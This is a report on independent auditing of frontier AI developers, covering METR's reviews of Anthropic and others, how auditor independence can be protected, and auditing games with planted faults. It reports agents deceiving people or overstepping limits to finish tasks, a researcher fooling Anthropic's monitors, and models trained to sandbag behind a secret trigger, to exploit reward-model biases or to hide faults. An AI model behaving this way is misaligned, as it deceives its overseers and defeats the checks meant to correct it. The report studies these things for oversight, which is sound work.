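On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the tasks, or to appear to have finished them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. On opportunity, the METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitors disabled or fooled them with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. This qualification matters because current models need to write out their reasoning for hard tasks, and a monitor can read it.

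The four companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. This was an improvement on arrangements in which METR had to submit a report for approval.

The remaining terms favoured the companies. METR noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, so some details that supported its main claims were redacted without a note. Four companies stayed to the end, but because any company could leave without public notice, readers cannot know whether a fifth dropped out after seeing its private report.

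METR also disclosed that it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, and it objected to redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons. It said it made these choices partly because it needed good working relationships with developers. Any auditor that depends on developers' goodwill has the same problem.

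It is good practice to leave poorly supported claims out of a report, but an auditor may cut the critical ones and keep flattering ones with equally poor support. To guard against this, the auditor can write down its standard of proof and have a colleague apply it to every sentence about a company, favourable or not.

METR deserves credit for disclosing all this in a footnote, but most people will read the conclusion elsewhere. METR's *Progress Report*, written for supporters, repeats the conclusion and praises the unprecedented access without mentioning the silent exit or the omitted claims.

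### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's second exercise included a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic paid METR nothing but gave it free use of models, mostly for data analysis.

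METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR varied its method of analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and when it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. These alternatives are useful to a reader because a factor of 1.1 would mean that little had changed. The public evidence alone therefore supports a much less confident conclusion than "twice as fast".

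METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

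METR now had an explicit right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted material. This was an improvement on the spring, when METR had used its own judgement about which redactions to mention. However, Anthropic still had the right, under older terms, to veto publication of the lighter review of its sabotage arguments that METR published on 20 October. Anthropic did not use the veto, and Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms in future.

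The access also allowed METR to compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa recounts that the private version had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

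The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but left out the company's doubt about it. An auditor who has read both versions may be the only outsider who can notice this omission, and should check the public version's wording as well as its numbers. In its November review of the same report, METR promised to describe every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

### What developers should disclose

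METR now proposes that developers work with it to produce and share evidence on three questions about losing control of AI:

- What has gone wrong with the developer's own AI agents, and could training be hiding signs of something worse?
- Could those agents do serious harm without anyone catching them?
- How much is AI speeding up the growth of the developer's capabilities?

The first question would cover the role of training in an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, which was outside the scope METR had agreed with OpenAI. None of the three questions covers customers who misuse a model, so an audit of that risk would need different questions.

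Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. She thinks companies' current claims are mostly too vague to verify, and that investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence. Publishing it would let rival companies copy each other's safety methods, which they mainly learn about from public documents because sharing them privately is legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from fast progress, could help set standards, and readers could judge how good the evaluator was. Cotra accepts that there are limits. For example, METR published its methods for the Hugging Face investigation but not its prompts or code.

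### Full publication or a summary

The best argument for redaction is that some evidence is dangerous in itself. A detailed account of how Anthropic sped up its research could help other companies do the same, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. Publication may also discourage developers from looking for problems. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR acknowledged this drawback and suggested sharing some information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

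One compromise is to publish a summary and give the full report to the developer's board. The board can stop a release, and sharing the report with it adds little risk of a leak. But the board also has an interest in the company's success, and giving it the full report doesn't help a bank or hospital judge whether the summary is fair.

A *regulator* is a better recipient, because it doesn't profit from the release and can compare several companies, but it would need secure storage and staff who understand the material. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) suggests that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the unredacted assessment. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He accepts the redactions as necessary for getting the assessment at all, but regrets that they cover the analysis of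 what might slow the acceleration. A subpoena might work once, but regular access would depend on what the law requires developers to hand over.

Readers of a summary also have to trust the auditor's judgement, and that trust is hardest to justify when experts could reasonably disagree about the evidence. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic had promised on 15 October that outside evaluators would share "evidence and reasoned conclusions", but three weeks later the public received the conclusions and less than half of the most informative evidence.

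The auditor should decide item by item what to publish, because neither publishing everything nor withholding everything works for every kind of evidence. Incidents, failure rates and mistakes in the developer's reasoning should normally be public, because they matter most to the people at risk and are of little use to a competitor. Training methods, exact computing budgets and working attacks can stay private. The auditor can often report a range instead of an exact figure.

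For the October 2025 review, Anthropic asked METR to judge its redactions by their scope, the reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. Any auditor could apply these four criteria. METR thought the redactions were justified on the whole, but recommended that Anthropic summarise some redacted information about how its models differed, and Anthropic did so.

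The report should then list what is missing. Lucas Sato of METR did this in a comment on its GPT-5 evaluation, where the redactions were details about METR's list of assumptions, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. None of these had affected the conclusions. Such a list takes three lines and belongs in the report itself. Ideally, it would also state whether each missing item strengthened or weakened the auditor's case.

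A second auditor or a regulator should read the unredacted report and confirm publicly that the published version gives a fair impression of it. Until someone does, readers can't be as confident in the findings as the auditor is, even if the auditor had good access. If the conclusion depends mainly on evidence readers can't see, the auditor should say so at the top of the report, as METR did in November.

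## Keeping the auditor independent

An auditor's judgement is harder to trust if the developer can punish the auditor for a bad report. Most auditors of frontier AI are in that position, because developers take part in audits voluntarily and negotiate the terms.

### Four levers

A developer can influence its auditor through selection, payment, access and publication.

*Selection* is the power to decide whether an audit happens and who does it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside assessments as something its members arrange "where appropriate", and the members judge when that is. A developer can press auditors to be lenient without ever asking them, because if it doesn't invite a strict auditor back, the others will notice.

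*Payment* threatens an auditor's independence mainly because the auditor may want to be hired again. A developer can promise to pay this year's fee whatever the auditor finds, but that doesn't guarantee the auditor next year's contract.

Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them access to future models. A developer can also apply this pressure without refusing access, by answering questions slowly or granting a shorter testing window.

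*Publication* rights let a developer edit, redact or block a report. Anthropic never used its vetoes over METR's reviews, but an auditor who knows the developer can block a report may soften a draft to avoid a veto.

An auditor that takes no fees can still depend on developers' cooperation. METR takes no fees, so it loses no income if a developer walks away, which is a real advantage over a firm that lives on fees. But of the 15 model evaluation reports that METR lists, it produced 12 in partnership with developers. The other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. If OpenAI or Anthropic stopped cooperating, METR could still test their public products, but it would lose the private evidence that makes its work valuable. It has admitted leaving some unflattering claims out of its Frontier Risk Report, partly to keep good working relationships.

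Refusing fees also makes an auditor dependent on donors, who have their own opinions and can stop giving. A better way to protect access would be a multi-year contract that the developer can end early only for stated reasons and with public notice.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to make auditors independent of their clients comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator.

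The system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. Yet regulators, auditors and plants agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Some auditors probably took no measurements.

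Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Working with the regulator, they took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years. The other 240 kept the old system. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
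- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced *back-checks*, repeating a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

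Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants under the old system without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, these auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, and had placed 73% of them just below it. The back-checks found 59% of plants over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant under the old system, compared with about 5% under the new rules.

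Some firms audited plants under both systems at once, and the same firm was less likely to report compliance at plants under the new rules, so better auditors don't explain the difference.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the comparison plants. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. The size of the average effect also depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

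The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this pattern. Readings just over the limit led to a closure warning or a power cut in less than 10% of cases, while readings more than ten times the limit did so in over 70%. Only the worst polluters were therefore likely to be punished after an honest report. The audits gave the regulator accurate information, but plants cleaned up only where they expected the regulator to act on it.

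Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package and can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that they helped. But the bonuses began at the same time for every plant under the new rules, so the experiment did not test this directly. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They also caution that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors if the system ran for more than two years.

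### The price of an honest report

A simple calculation shows why back-checks need penalties behind them. Suppose an AI auditor has found a serious problem, and reporting it brings a 50% chance of losing $1 million of future work. Honesty then costs the auditor $500,000 on average. A false report costs nothing unless someone catches it. If the chance of a back-check is q and the penalty for a false report is P, lying costs q × P on average, so honesty pays only when

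q × P > $500,000.

| Chance of a back-check | Penalty needed to make honesty pay |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than $5 million |
| 20%, as in Gujarat | More than $2.5 million |
| 50% | More than $1 million |

These figures hold only if a back-check always exposes a false report. If the second team misses half of the false reports it checks, every penalty in the table doubles.

A small nonprofit would go bankrupt before paying a $5 million fine, which is about five times the estimated cost of a level 2 audit. Raising a fine above what an auditor owns adds little deterrence. Losing a licence may work better for an established auditor, because it ends the income from every client at once. An auditor whose licence is worth $2 million would need to face a back-check more than 25% of the time to be deterred.

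Reducing the auditor's temptation to hide bad findings is usually cheaper. If someone other than the developer assigns the auditor, an adverse report might bring only a 5% chance of losing the work. Reporting honestly then costs the auditor an expected $50,000, and with a 10% chance of a back-check, a penalty above $500,000 is enough to deter a false report. The Gujarat reform reduced the temptation by taking hiring away from the plants, and it also checked the auditors' readings.

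Even auditors who would refuse to lie for money, as most would, can describe a significant problem as a minor one without noticing any dishonesty. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors can't stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Fines do little about a bias the auditor isn't aware of, which is another reason to change who hires auditors.

### What carries over to AI

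AI developers choose their auditors, as the Gujarat plants did, so the auditors have much the same incentive to please whoever chose them. Back-checks would also work for the parts of an AI audit that a second team can measure again. That team could regrade stored test outputs, rerun a sample of evaluations, or try an attack through a route to the model that the first auditor reported as filtered.

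Bonuses for agreeing with a back-checker work less well for judgements than for measurements. Two people with the same instrument will get similar readings from a chimney, but no instrument can measure whether the risk of catastrophe from a model is "very low", and honest experts disagree about that even inside METR. Auditors paid for agreement would have a reason to give the conventional answer. It would be safer to pay for accuracy only on facts that a second team can measure, and to have that team judge separately whether the first auditor's evidence supports its reasoning.

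Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms were active. The AI Evaluator Forum started in December 2025 with eight testing organisations. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI at specialist nonprofits and government institutes. For an audit of biological risks, two or three organisations might be qualified and free of conflicts, so a developer could guess which one would be assigned.

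An auditor also needs months to learn how a frontier developer works, whereas measuring a plant's emissions took about a day per visit. For complex clients, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. With a three-year assignment, an auditor wouldn't have to start from nothing each year, and the developer still couldn't dismiss the auditor for a bad report. But the two sides would have more time to become friendly, which makes back-checks more important.

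The Gujarat regulator could close a plant that failed to submit an audit. Even so, about 30% of the plants submitted none in a given year, some because they had closed or because they disputed that the rule applied to them. A developer whose audit is voluntary can withdraw if it dislikes the auditor it is randomly assigned.

### Enron, the PCAOB and Boeing

Duflo and colleagues point out that concern for reputation has not been enough to keep well-known auditors honest in the United States, though they agree that reputation matters more in a market with few auditors.

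Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after years of false accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, including consulting. Andersen had an excellent reputation to protect, and the scandal destroyed the firm.

In response, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of listed companies and can fine or ban them. The law also stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and made a committee of the company's board responsible for hiring the auditor. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had asked for mandatory rotation of auditors, but Congress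 did not adopt it.

The inspections seem to have helped. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect their auditors, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare foreign auditors who were subject to inspection with those who weren't. In a 2016 study, he found that those subject to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. The countries differed in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. Brundage and colleagues cite research showing that audits also improved when lead auditors had to sign their reports, a practice AI auditors could readily adopt.

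However, inspection hasn't made audits reliable. PCAOB inspectors found that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023. The PCAOB picks riskier audits to review, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

Credit ratings provide some evidence about the effect of payment itself. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

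Boeing's case is closer to self-assessment. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees act on its behalf to certify parts of the company's aircraft, including much of the 737 MAX. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. A congressional investigation later published a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees doing this certification work reported undue pressure.

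A 2020 law gave the regulator more control over who does this work and banned interference with it. It is hard to tell whether this helped. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight, but the fault was in assembly, and the law mainly concerned design approval.

Outside evaluators who work at an AI developer with company laptops may resemble Boeing's certifiers. The main difference is that Boeing decided its certifiers' pay and promotion, while METR's staff at Anthropic remain METR employees. Any developer that embeds outside evaluators should ensure that they remain employees of their own organization.

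### Comparing the remedies

Evaluators have begun by setting rules for themselves. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, bars payment that depends on results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a client. Under the standard, evaluators also choose their own methods and report any limits on access or publication.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks and helped write AEF-1, has published how it applies the standard. It asks some companies to cover the costs of an assessment, takes no money from others, and discloses which ones pay. Developers can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information from a report, but they can't redact results to hide poor performance. Where it judges disclosure appropriate, SecureBio also publishes its own report next to the developer's to help keep its findings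 from being taken out of context.

These are good rules, but evaluators wrote them for themselves, and no outside body checks whether they follow them. Disclosing a conflict also doesn't remove it. METR belongs to the forum, yet Anthropic could still edit METR's summary of its Mythos 5.1 evaluation, so readers can't infer from membership who controlled the text.

| Remedy | What it weakens | What it leaves | Main obstacle in frontier AI |
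|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Payment for good results; hidden limits on publication | The developer still picks the auditor and controls access to the next model | No outside enforcement |
| Cooling-off periods | Hopes of a job at the client; loyalty to a recent employer | Friendships and shared opinions | Few experts, many of them from developers |
| Revenue caps | Dependence on one client's fees | Dependence on access | Few clients |
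| Pooled funding | The link between a client's satisfaction and the fee | Whoever runs the pool may favour the companies | Developers have to agree to pay |
| Assigned auditors | Shopping for a lenient auditor | Access and publication | Few auditors; developers can withdraw from voluntary audits |
| A regulator of auditors | All four levers, if the law gives it the power | Political or industry influence on the regulator | Needs legislation and expert staff |

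*Revenue caps* in other professions often limit the fees from one client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual total. An auditor that earned equal fees from five frontier developers would get 20% from each, exceeding both limits. It would need at least seven equal clients to stay under 15%. An auditor with a $1 million contract would need total fees of about $6.7 million to meet the same cap. Brundage and colleagues therefore think that AI may need a higher cap, or that auditors could add clients outside frontier AI.

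Cooling-off periods cause a similar shortage, because the people who best understand how frontier models work have often just left a company that trains them. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting these people do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor without such ties. They would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company under audit. Other team members could keep their shares but would have to disclose them. Former employees of private companies often can't sell their shares at short notice, so a complete ban would exclude many of them.

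*Pooled funding* would copy the central pool in Gujarat. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an AI Assessment Fund that frontier companies would pay into. The Frontier Model Forum would convene the founders and provide the first money. Philanthropy now fills part of the funding gap, but the proposal calls it too unpredictable and too small. A pooled fund would be an improvement because the money would no longer come from a single client. But the Forum shouldn't also choose the auditors, because it is the developers' own association and they would still control as a group who audits them.

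Insurers could pay for audits instead. They lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they want accurate audits. This suits ordinary losses, such as an agent deleting a customer's records, better than catastrophes. An insurer can't lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to care whether a disaster would cost ten times its capital or a thousand times. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on new payment models by the end of 2026 but did not recommend a particular one, because there is so little evidence.

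One proposal is to regulate auditors through a nonprofit modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It would set standards, accredit auditors, have a second team repeat some audits with the same access as the first, and fine or expel auditors who broke the rules. Governments would approve its standards, and people from outside the AI and auditing industries would hold many of its board seats. If auditors had to register with a state, the nonprofit would at least have an initial list of auditors to oversee.

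Developers could adopt most of the Gujarat design without a law. They could pay three years of fees in advance into a fund, let a body they don't control draw auditors from a list, and give a second team the access it needs to repeat a fifth of the work. A developer could still refuse to renew the funding after three years, but it would have to do so publicly and for every auditor on the list at once.

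### Effective altruism and the evaluators

By September 2026, some White House officials and AI executives considered the established evaluators too close to the top AI companies, according to Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026). Critics also singled out people at METR and elsewhere for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to look for the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

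The critics could point out that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the field has always been small and that people from frontier companies are well suited to judging models.

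The two complaints imply opposite biases, since an auditor who fears a catastrophe might exaggerate the danger and one with friends at a developer might play it down. METR repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, which doesn't fit the first complaint well. Shared beliefs can still affect which risks auditors look for. Those who worry most about losing control of AI may spend too little time on discrimination or on chatbots that harm teenagers. Excluding everyone with a strong view about AI would leave few experts, so it makes more sense to set the criteria before the tests and include auditors with different priorities.

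The family tie is a more ordinary problem, and other professions have rules for it. Nothing in Curi's report shows that it affected the investigation, but METR's answer depends on dates that outsiders have to take on trust. A rule requiring investigators to disclose their relatives' current and prospective roles before an investigation begins would have settled the question.

The proposed alternatives also have conflicts of interest. Elon Musk, who runs a frontier developer, suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. Rivals have the expertise, but they have reasons to steal secrets, exaggerate each other's faults or go easy on each other in return for the same treatment. The White House preferred to let the industry police itself. One official told Curi that the companies' leaders "are not 12-year-olds", but self-policing gives outsiders no way to check the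 companies' claims.

### Security firms or specialist nonprofits

A second dispute concerns qualifications. On 29 September 2026, the White House released an accord in which AI companies agreed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai argued in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord has a serious gap because it doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. Two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

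Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited security and AI assessments and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms. The argument is still strong. Accredited firms work to written standards of competence and outsiders review their work, whereas a specialist nonprofit may do excellent research without anyone checking its procedures. Firms like Schellman also have long experience of testing whether a company follows its own controls, which is a large part of a company audit.

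The specialists have the advantage of knowing how models behave. A security firm can confirm that a filter has an owner, a written policy and a log without noticing that the model detects when it is being tested. Brundage and colleagues describe ordinary security auditing as mature, but consider methods for AI-specific risks, including those for protecting model weights, far less developed. Certification also has limits. METR had two security incidents in 2026 despite holding a certificate. Accredited firms also usually take their fees from the company they assess, the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

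Desai accepts that an audit needs both kinds of expertise. The accountants' professional body AICPA and the AI assurance company AIUC have started to combine them, pairing a standard security examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. For a frontier developer, one lead auditor could take responsibility for the whole report and hire specialists for the parts it can't judge. The lead should be the auditor with the fewest ties to the developer, because hiring specialists to fill gaps in expertise is easier than making up for a lack of independence.

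### Government evaluators

A government institute doesn't need a developer's fees, so it is an obvious candidate to audit frontier AI or to check the auditors. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, nevertheless calls private third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of AI. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Events in the United States have shown why relying on one government's institute alone would be risky.

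The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. The officials would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had invited six months earlier to help run the centre.

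In November, two former officials said that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Both spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that political staff could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Supporters of the move think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. It needs the money, as its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in.

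No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a CAISI finding. But the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Without those reports, outsiders can't tell whether the White House is suppressing the centre's findings or the centre is just short of staff.

A fixed term for its director, a protected budget and a legal duty to publish would help keep CAISI independent, and it could still brief the White House. The institutes could also test models together. Nine of the network's members, all except the United States, announced a joint evaluation of AI agents in July 2025. If several institutes tested the same model and each had the right to publish, no single government could suppress a bad result.

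## Testing auditors with planted faults

An independent auditor with good access can still be bad at finding faults, and nobody can tell from its reports alone. No one knows all the faults in a real frontier model, so there is no way to score a clean report. It may mean that the model is sound or that the auditor missed something. Financial auditors get some feedback, because frauds like Enron's eventually come out. A back-check by a second team shows whether two auditors agree, but both may be using the same inadequate method.

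To measure how often an auditing method works, researchers need models whose faults they already know. They usually train a fault into an existing model and call the result a *model organism*, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. They then run an *auditing game*, in which auditors who haven't been told what the fault is try to find it.

### How an auditing game works

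1. A *red team* trains a fault into one or more models and checks that it is really there.
2. The red team also prepares sound models, ideally with harmless oddities that might look suspicious.
3. A referee fixes the rules: what access the auditors get, how long they have, and what counts as a correct answer.
4. A *blue team* of auditors investigates the models and submits a verdict on each, with a probability and the evidence for it.
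5. The referee compares the verdicts with the answer key.

Auditors are scored on their *detection rate*, the share of faulty models they flag, and their *false-alarm rate*, the share of sound models they flag. Both are needed because an auditor could detect every fault by flagging every model, or avoid all false alarms by flagging none.

### A model with a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known game. The target was a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to a later account in Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's venue for research on the internals of models, the researchers planted the fault in two steps. They first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the programs that score a model's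 answers during training. Some of the biases were silly, such as scoring recipes higher for including chocolate, and some were harmful, such as scoring answers lower for advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases without revealing why.

The model showed dozens of odd behaviors because it was exploiting known errors in the scoring, and the auditors had to find this common cause. Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions through an API, and failed.

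The winning teams searched the training data and provoked the model into revealing things outside its usual role as an assistant. They also used *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's activations into features that people can recognise, such as "recipes with chocolate". The training data mattered most, because a team with a hint about reward models could search for that term and find the documents about the fictional study.

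This result supports giving auditors more than API access, but only one team had API access alone, and that team may have been less skilled or less lucky than the others. A natural fault also might not come with documents that describe it. And because the game included no models without faults, it couldn't measure false alarms.

### The sandbagging game

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) did measure them in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran the game, in which the blue team received five models. Two were sandbaggers, which deliberately underperformed on some tests, and three were sound. A secret trigger restored the sandbaggers' full performance, so the red team could prove that these models had the ability. To win, the blue team had to put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for both sandbaggers and at 50% or less for every sound model.

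In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and used *probes*, which are simple classifiers used to detect signs of deception in a model's activations. It judged one of the five models correctly, flagging one sandbagger, missing the other, Cedar, and wrongly flagging all three sound models. Its report stated, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

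One of the sound models was a copy of the weak model that the blue team had as a trusted reference, padded to look larger. The team estimated a 95% chance that this copy was sandbagging. They had expected a larger model to do better, so they mistook its lack of ability for deliberate underperformance.

The probes had correctly pointed to Cedar, but the blue team didn't rely on them. Its caution was understandable, because harmless habits of speech had set the probes off in other models.

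For the second phase, the team got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It trained a model on a single correct answer to a test question and looked for a jump in the test score. This identified Cedar as a sandbagger, and the team also cleared one of the sound models. But the team ran out of time to try the method on the one task where the other sandbagger underperformed, and it lowered its estimate for that model from 93% to 49%. The final score was two out of five. Later analysis showed that the training would have raised the missed model's score on that task by about 35 percentage points.

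A model that wasn't sandbagging also gained 10 points on one test from the same training, so a jump in the score doesn't prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging before they measure a dangerous ability, instead of relying on detection. This advice suits an auditor who wants to know what a model can do, but it doesn't help one who needs to know whether the model would deceive its testers.

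The rules may have made the blue team's judgement look worse than it was. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities to reach the winning thresholds. In an easier practice game, the team had caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms. With one team and so few models, neither game can establish a detection rate.

### AuditBench and its 56 faulty models

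People can't repeat an auditing game with the same planted fault, because they already know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor instead. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 faults, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They used four training recipes for each fault, producing 56 models, and also trained every model not to confess.

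The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated one model at a time until it had written 25,000 tokens. It then submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any matched the planted fault. The agent made 16 attempts at each model, so testing one tool took 896 runs, in which the agent wrote about 22 million tokens.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent sets instructions and asks questions | 35.5% |
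| Text completion, with automatic prompts | The target continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with automatic prompts | The target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with automatic prompts | The target continues an answer whose first words someone else chose | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with prompts from the agent | As above | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | The agent reads about conversations that another auditing program held | 30.9% |
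| Honesty steering | The tool alters the target's activations to push it towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Each used a second model to write many varied prompts, and without it they were no better than ordinary chat. Tools that read or altered the internals improved results on some of the easier models, but never matched the best tools that worked without them.

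The way the researchers planted the fault affected success rates as much as the choice of tool did. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Someone choosing a tool by its results on the easy models would therefore have learned very little about how well it worked on the hard ones.

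These rates overstate the agent's ability in one respect, because it needed only one correct guess in ten to succeed. Every target also had a fault, so AuditBench doesn't measure how often the agent would report a fault in a sound model.

### Why a good tool may not help an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced relevant evidence when tested alone but didn't improve the agent's results. They call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and give three reasons for it.

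Auditing agents often fail to use the tools they are given. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never called it. When agents had prefilling, they often made the target begin its response with words it would probably have written anyway, which revealed nothing.

A noisy tool can also distract the agent from better work. Agents with the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. Agents with the summaries found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60. Honesty steering did more damage, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent investigated those.

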